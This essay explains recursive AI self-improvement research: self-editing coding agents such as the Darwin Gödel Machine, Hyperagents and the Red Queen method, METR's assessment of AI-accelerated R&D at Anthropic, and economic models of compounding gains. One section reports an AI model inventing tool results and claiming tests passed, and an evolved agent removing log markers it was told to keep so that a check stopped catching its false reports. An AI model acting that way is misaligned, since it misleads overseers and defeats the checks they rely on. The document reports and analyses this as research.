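An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no working children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. This keeps the search from focusing only on the agent with the highest score.

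Weaker agents in the archive can lead to better ones. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

### What it gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14% to 38% on the Polyglot tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

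The researchers also ran reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always edits the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. But that version is a weak baseline, because it had to build on the newest agent even when the last change had made it worse. The version in the last row is a stronger baseline because it goes back to the best agent so far, as a sensible engineer would. Compared with that version, choosing parents more widely raised the score by about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Polyglot.

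The second row is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that version, the agents could get better at coding, but the starting agent always did the editing. The full system finished 10 or 11 points higher on both benchmarks, which suggests that its later agents were better at making improvements. SWE-bench Verified also provides more direct evidence, since 51% of the full system's child agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit.

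This is close to a swap test, but the budgets differed. The full run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the extra money probably went to testing, since more of the full system's children worked and testing one on 60 tasks cost about $350. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was repeatable.

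The SWE-bench Verified score is not a held-out result, because the benchmark's tasks guided the search and o1 could read its private tests when diagnosing a failure. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. The transfer results are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench Verified, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

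Switching the language model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the harness had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, the harness added about one percentage point with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count the Polyglot result as a successful transfer, but the gain amounts to about three tasks and could easily be chance.

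SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a measure of progress. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The 50% score is therefore less meaningful than it seemed in 2025. The comparisons between versions are more reliable, because all versions used the same model and were scored with the same faulty tests.

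### How one version defeated a check on false reports

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented results stayed in the agent's context, so it later treated them as real.

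The researchers used a separate run to test whether the system could stop itself from imitating tool calls. The agent's code added special markers to its log whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, it had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to two points per task by avoiding imitations and using real tools.

One version scored 1.67 without tampering with the check, after its ancestors had tried fixes such as deleting invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the log markers it had been instructed not to change. The false reports continued, but the check could no longer detect them.

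Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent, and the agent never changed it. But the check relied on a log produced by the agent's own code. Protecting the checking code is not enough if the agent can alter what that code reads. The researchers found the problem because the archive keeps a record of every change. They report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code.

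It's unclear whether the model meant to defeat the check. The edit replaced the markers with a tidier log format, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons. The search would have rewarded the change either way.

### Why coding is a special case

An agent that gets better at finding the right file, changing a few lines and testing the result can use those skills on its own harness, so a gain on a coding benchmark might lead to further gains. Getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not help it edit its own code.

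Even in coding, an agent's skill is only loosely linked to its potential for further improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, including one described in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that estimates an agent's potential from its descendants' scores. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its descendants average 40%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants average 50%. A is the better programmer, but B looks like the better starting point for further changes. On both benchmarks, this method found better agents than earlier self-improving systems did, in less time.

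The original system also could not change the instructions o1 used to diagnose failures, an important part of the improver. People had written those instructions for coding, so someone would have to rewrite them for any other kind of work.

### Hyperagents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limit. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and a revised version followed in November. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. At first, the task agent makes only one call to a language model, and the meta agent has only a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

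Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. This gain was similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although hyperagents had no instructions designed for coding.

The researchers then tried two other kinds of work in the same run. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a machine-learning paper. In reward design, it wrote the formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the search, the task was to make the robot walk forward. The held-out test was to make it raise its body as high as possible, which requires learning to jump.

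The table gives each system's median scores on held-out tasks over five runs, along with the scores of the starting agent and existing human designs.

| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
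| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Existing human design | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0.00 to 0.71 in paper review overstates the useful gain, which is nearer 20 points than 71. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Guessing would be right about half the time, and one version that accepted 99% of the papers was right on 49%.

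Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks. They did about as well as the version that people had adapted to each field (their lead over it is not statistically significant), without needing that human help.

### Whether the meta agent got better at improving

Zhang and colleagues used a fourth kind of work, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, to test whether the improver had improved. They took hyperagents from the finished runs on paper review and reward design and moved them to this new task. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, and could not change itself during that time. The researchers also transferred the two parts separately:

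| What they transferred | Median gain in test score | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The first and third rows form a swap test because they share the same starting task agent and number of rounds and differ only in the improver. The worst run with an evolved meta agent gained far more than the best run with the original one. AIDE²'s ignition test showed no such difference, so this result is stronger evidence that a system made itself better at producing improvements. Agents from the human-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such ability when the researchers moved them to the same task.

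The evolved meta agents had picked up habits that would help in almost any field, such as recording how each version performed and leaving notes for later rounds. In one note, an agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. Some also added a check for lopsided answers, which led to a correction of the reviewer that accepted nearly everything.

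However, the original meta agent was easy to beat because it usually left the grader's score at or near zero after 50 rounds, probably because the answers were still in the wrong format. The comparison also controlled for the number of rounds but not for compute, and an evolved agent may make more model calls in each round.

The advantage did not clearly last, either. After both kinds of hyperagent kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.64 and the new ones 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think this supports the possibility that improvements compound, partly because gains are harder to make at higher scores. I think the results more naturally suggest that the early advantage mostly disappeared.

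The meta agent could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. A side experiment started with random choice of parents and let the agents rewrite that rule. In every run, the agents came up with a form of the bandit rule that AIDE²'s final agent also uses. The average score on the two tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the agents' own rules and 0.53 with the human-designed rule, but none of these differences is significant.

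Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and the fixed evaluator may be the reason.

### The ceiling of a fixed test

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Every agent passes 60 of them, and another 10 have faulty tests that reject correct answers. Only the remaining 30 can show differences between agents. An agent that passes all 30 scores 90, and so does every better agent. A loop that keeps the higher-scoring agent then can't select for further improvement, and any further gain in score is noise.

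In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents with equal scores would differ only in how many children they had, so the search would wander among them. The selection rule also excludes any agent with a perfect score from becoming a parent.

Improvements become hard to measure well before an agent passes every task. If an agent already passes 27 of the 30 useful tasks, a better version can gain at most three, and ordinary variation between runs can hide a gain that small.

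Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at Cambridge, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that the test limits how good such an agent can become. This claim is slightly too strong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also improved on a benchmark that wasn't used to select them. But when two agents score equally, the loop has no basis for selecting the one with better unmeasured skills.

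People usually respond by writing a harder benchmark. This takes a lot of work, and for a task such as writing a research paper there may be no direct test to make harder.

### How the Red Queen method changes the evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator develop along with the agent. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

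Each entry in the archive contains agents that do the work, evaluators that judge it, and a meta agent that can edit both. The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the work, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. For a paper reviewer, the answers are real conference decisions; for a grader of mathematical proofs, human grades; and for a code reviewer, records of which code changes were accepted or rejected.

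At the end of an epoch, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor takes over. This estimate is a low value that the evaluator's true accuracy probably exceeds. If the threshold is the 5th percentile, an evaluator that got 9 of 10 examples right gets an estimate of about 64%, while one that got 80 of 100 right gets about 73%. The second one wins because a high score on only a few examples is more likely to be luck. In a tie, the current evaluator stays.

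The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing scores from two evaluators would make the ranking meaningless. It keeps other results, such as those from a benchmark's own tests.

Regrading old work costs money, so the epochs get longer as the search goes on. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 regradings. Regrading everything after every evaluation would take about 500,000.

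### What it gained over a fixed evaluator

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the Red Queen system kept the benchmark's own tests and added a code reviewer that improved during the search. The baseline was a version of hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search method and a fixed evaluator. Both systems used GPT-6 Astra. At low reasoning effort, the Red Queen agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, the baseline's agent passed 75.0%, and GPT-6 Astra in a simple standard harness passed 68.8%.

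The lead over the baseline is uncertain because each method had only one run and the gap may be only two tasks: the two rates match 23 and 21 passes out of 28. On Polyglot, the Red Queen agent led by 71.7% to 69.9% and needed fewer tokens.

A reviewer might help partly because it shares much of its code with the programmer. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted changes were to code that both used, so work on one could also improve the other.

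The reward-design experiment changed the task instead of the judge. After one epoch of ordinary walking, the system put a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path. All five of these searches produced a robot that could jump in the held-out test, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. The average held-out score rose from 0.306 to 0.365.

Paper writing had no benchmark, so four AI reviewers judged the papers. With similar amounts of search, the average acceptance rate was 38.8% for the Red Queen writer and 21.8% for the baseline writer. One reviewer came from the Red Queen run itself, but the gain remains without it (42.0% versus 25.7%). These rates only measure how often the papers persuaded AI reviewers, which may share the same blind spots.

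The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. At the point where the researchers compared costs, the Red Queen system and the baseline had the same average grade, 3.73 out of 7. A longer search raised the Red Queen system's grade to 4.33, against 4.07 for an existing human-designed system. Without the Red Queen system's own grader on the panel, the two were almost equal, at 4.03 and 4.08. The human-designed system also produced more proofs that earned full marks.

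### A harder evaluator or just a different one

A new evaluator can give lower scores without being a better test. Suppose the old evaluator passes four solutions, of which only A and B are correct, and three candidates compete to replace it:

| Solution | Correct? | Old | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
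| C | No | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| D | No | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three candidates are stricter than the old evaluator, but only the first is a better test, because it catches mistakes and still passes good work. The second rejects everything, and the third only changes which solutions it favors.

Iacob and colleagues show that replacing an evaluator permanently changed the ranking of the agents in the archive. When they kept the old scores instead of deleting them, the ranking hardly changed. This proves that the replacement affected the search, but the third candidate would also have changed the ranking.

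Better evidence would come from labelled examples that were not used to choose the evaluator. On those examples, a stricter evaluator should catch faults that the old one missed, without rejecting more good work. The proof grader nearly meets this standard, since it agreed with human grades more often than the fixed graders did. On DeepSWE, only the best code reviewer rejected most of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests.

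A second test would run two searches from the same starting agent on the same budget, one with the old evaluator and one with the new, and compare the resulting agents on an outside benchmark. The main DeepSWE result comes close to this test, but its baseline had no code reviewer, so some or all of the gain could have come from adding one, whether or not the reviewer improved.

The paper reviewer is the hardest case to judge. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and gave new reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at about the same rate, roughly 30%.

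This reviewer had become much harsher, and fairer between people and machines, but it predicted conference decisions less accurately than the lenient reviewer. It got about 80% of the decisions in the anchor right. Conferences had accepted half the papers in the anchor, while this reviewer accepted only 32%. These figures imply that for every 100 papers, it wrongly accepted about one and wrongly rejected about 19.

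Rewarding a reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers also assumes that those papers are bad, which is probably true of most of them now. If the writer improved enough to produce a good paper, the reviewer would still be rewarded for rejecting it.

Once an evaluator agrees with every trusted answer in the anchor, the anchor can't help to choose a better evaluator, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit the method. In paper review, an evaluator can also do well on the anchor but judge the agent's papers badly, because the anchor consists of papers written by people. Human reviewers could check for this by reading the generated papers without knowing who or what wrote them, but the researchers did not show the papers to any human reviewers.

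## AI research at Anthropic: how much AI speeds up its own development

An AI company that uses its models to build their successors runs a much larger loop than AIDE² or the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its researchers and agents propose changes to the next model, try them on smaller models and keep what works. When the next model is ready, they use it to build the one after that. The improver in this loop is the whole company, including its people, agents and computers. To tell whether the company is getting better at improving its models, an observer would need to know whether the models are improving faster than they used to, and how much of the change comes from AI.

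In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published internal figures on how much AI speeds up AI development. It then let METR, which had found faults in KernelBench, examine much more internal information.

### What Claude does, and what people still decide

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing the code and running the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

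Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, so real training runs have not become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started with the same code.

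In another experiment, agents did more of the research themselves, studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

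Skill at choosing a direction is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

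Anthropic selected both sets of moments based on how well the researcher had done, so neither set shows how often Claude would choose better than the researcher in ordinary work. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although a judge from the same family of models may favor the same kinds of choices as Claude.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that an AI system can design and develop its successor without people, and says that AI has not reached that point. But a company could get steadily better at improving its models long before then, while people still choose the direction.

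### Why lines of code do not measure research progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose, for example, that an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude needs twice as many lines to do the same job, those 800 lines are equivalent to 400 of the old ones. If 250 of those 400 are for minor tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, and are a tenth as valuable as ordinary code, the day's work is equivalent to 150 + 25 = 175 of the old lines, so the engineer's output is 1.75 times what it was.

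Even useful code does not improve a model until someone has tested the idea behind it. If writing code took up 40% of a research project and Claude made that part eight times as fast, the project would still take 65% as long, because the rest of the work, such as waiting for training runs and interpreting results, would not speed up. Code review is already one such limit at Anthropic, where engineers struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

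Surveying staff avoids counting lines of code but has its own problems. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

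In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey as evidence of low risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge productivity gains from AI. Staff have since reported larger gains. In informal polls in October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

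### How METR measured the company's progress

METR avoided much of this difficulty by looking at the models instead of the people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

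METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not try the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had not asked to try them.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons between new models and older ones tested on easier benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and the table gives the later rate as a multiple of the earlier one.

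| Basis | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using other evidence too | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Most of the METR team agreed that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

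The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose models go from passing 30% of an older benchmark to 60% in one year, then make the same gain on a newer benchmark the next year. Progress was steady if the tasks in both benchmarks cover an equally wide range of difficulty, but twice as fast in the second year if the newer tasks cover a range twice as wide. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed this assumption, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

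METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise was only catching up. That would support the lower figure. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it was and support the higher figure.

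The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The newer internal models continued the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes any later speedup look larger.

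The most reasonable estimate seems to be a rate 1.5 to 2.5 times the earlier one, and some acceleration is much more likely than none. This applies to *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The index provides little evidence about other tasks.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models could improve faster even without help from AI if a company spent more on training, hired more researchers or found a good idea. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. If the same share applied to the whole rise from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without it. But the share probably changed over the year. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late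 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw Anthropic's figures and is most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, as the explanation for the acceleration. More training compute usually produces a better model, so a company that started increasing it faster would also improve its models faster.

Other causes are harder to rule out, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said AI could have a large effect because people now try far more of the experiments they used to skip when each idea took a day or two to implement.

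Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers also need computing for their experiments, which METR's finding on training compute does not address. If AI helps them test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing for those tests. Tadepalli estimates that counting the growth in experimental computing separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

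This dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the acceleration that came from that computing power. But the difference between direct and indirect causes matters for predicting future progress, because acceleration that depends on buying more chips would slow down if the company could not get them.

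Anthropic has changed its explanation for the faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, describes the company's figures from April 2026. With a break in the trend at Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, or 1.86 times as fast. That is almost the same as METR's November estimate, but in April Anthropic credited the improvement to human research. METR's view that AI became more important during the year could reconcile the two explanations. They could also differ because a benchmark trend shows that progress sped up but not why.

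A company could get better evidence from an experiment similar to a swap test. It could give some research teams an older model for a few months, with the same staffing and computing power as the other teams, and compare how much each group improved the next model. The experiment would put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors, and ideas would spread between the groups, but it would separate the effect of AI from the effects of hiring and computing power far better than comparing one year's progress with the next.

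### What Anthropic kept secret

Outsiders cannot check METR's judgement on causes, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

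Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz adds that they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see how it looked for one.

METR could at least say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help competitors go faster.

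That reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be useful to any competitor. It also means the best evidence on the subject will probably stay secret as long as companies compete. Publishing everything would not settle the matter either. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are uncertain how to combine it.

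### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The difference between 1.8 and 2 matters because Anthropic has a formal threshold at two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, two conditions must hold:

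1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to growth in computing or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times, which would have been more fairly described as "roughly two" than "less than two".

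METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She says that doubling the pace of overall progress would require speeding up the researchers themselves by much more, perhaps tenfold.

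The two sides mostly accept the same figures but differ on how to apply the policy. One problem is that METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by an average of 14 points a year in METR's baseline period, but by 16 in the fastest sustained period. A current rate of 26.6 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.7 times the fastest rate. Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 makes such a gap likely.

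The word "expects", however, makes the speed requirement in the first condition easier to meet, because Anthropic only has to expect progress to double, even if it has not yet observed this. There is therefore little difference between saying that the company may imminently meet the threshold and saying that it has met it. The second condition requires only a plausible link to AI. METR's estimate of 80% satisfies this condition, although Tadepalli's lower estimate would make that more doubtful.

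On the published evidence, Anthropic is so close to its threshold that whether it has crossed it depends on how someone reads the policy. Because the threshold is meant as an early warning, it seems safer to act as if the company has crossed it.

### Why these abilities are becoming harder to measure

On 20 November, METR published results for models available to the public. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. They measure length by how long a skilled person takes, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean the model works for ten hours. On METR's original tasks, time horizons had been doubling about every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue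 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would probably take people far longer than the original ones.

METR needed the new tasks because models were passing too many of the old ones. With the old tasks, it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. Suppose a model passes 90% of tasks that take a person an hour, 80% of those that take eight hours and 70% of those that take 16. If the test has no tasks longer than 16 hours, the evaluators know that the horizon is above 16 hours but have to guess the task length at which the success rate would fall to 50%. A coding agent faces the same limit when it passes nearly every task in its benchmark.

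Longer tasks are expensive to build because someone has to do each one to find out how long it takes a person, and a month-long task costs a month's pay each time. METR therefore relies on estimates for some of the longest ones. Anthropic has a similar problem with its own tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

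Comparison with skilled people is also becoming less useful on tasks such as Anthropic's speed test, where Mythos Preview far outperformed them.

Tasks that require judgement raise a different difficulty, because people have to grade the answers. Newsroom America describes two such tasks. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

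Companies also have less feedback for training models on tasks that are hard to score. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI has measured faster AI progress, but it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

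The doubling at Anthropic may therefore overstate progress on the parts of research that people still do. One of those parts is designing evaluations, which matters more than most because a loop can only select for what its evaluator measures.

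## Whether the gains compound, and whether they reach work without a reliable test

Anthropic's doubled pace does not show that its gains compound. A company can double its speed once and stay there, or slow down again as the easy improvements run out. Gains compound only if each improvement helps produce the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.

### How much of each gain comes back

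Suppose AI makes a research team 10% more productive, the team builds a better AI, and that AI brings a further gain *r* times as large as the first. Adding up the gains gives

```
total = 10% × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 10% / (1 − r)      (if r is below 1)
```

At *r* = 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, totaling 20%. At *r* = 1, every round adds another 10% and the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. For AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, *r* was only about 0.01, even on a generous assumption.

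*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, called a reproduction number, and points out that it can be hard to estimate from outside. The first few rounds look much the same at *r* = 0.95 and *r* = 1.05, although the total levels off at 200% in the first case and keeps growing in the second. Progress can also be fast while *r* is below 1, for instance if a company keeps buying computers.

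### When ideas get harder to find

There is no reason for *r* to stay constant, because research tends to get harder as a field advances. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI capability (strictly, the efficiency of its algorithms) and *L* the amount of research effort. Then

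```
growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)
```

The exponent *λ* measures the returns to research effort. If it is 0.7, twice the effort makes progress 1.6 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to *A*, the formula becomes

```
growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)
```

Each doubling of capability takes less time than the last if *λ* is larger than *β*, and more time if *λ* is smaller. For example, if *λ* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months with *β* = 0.5, or 13.8 and 15.8 months with *β* = 0.9. With *β* = 0.5, capability in the formula becomes infinite in under eight years.

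AI could do all the research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, who thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. They look instead for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing. The record of older industries is discouraging, since steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

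### The computing bottleneck

Researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard economic formula:

```
F = [ γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) ] ^ (σ/(σ−1))
```

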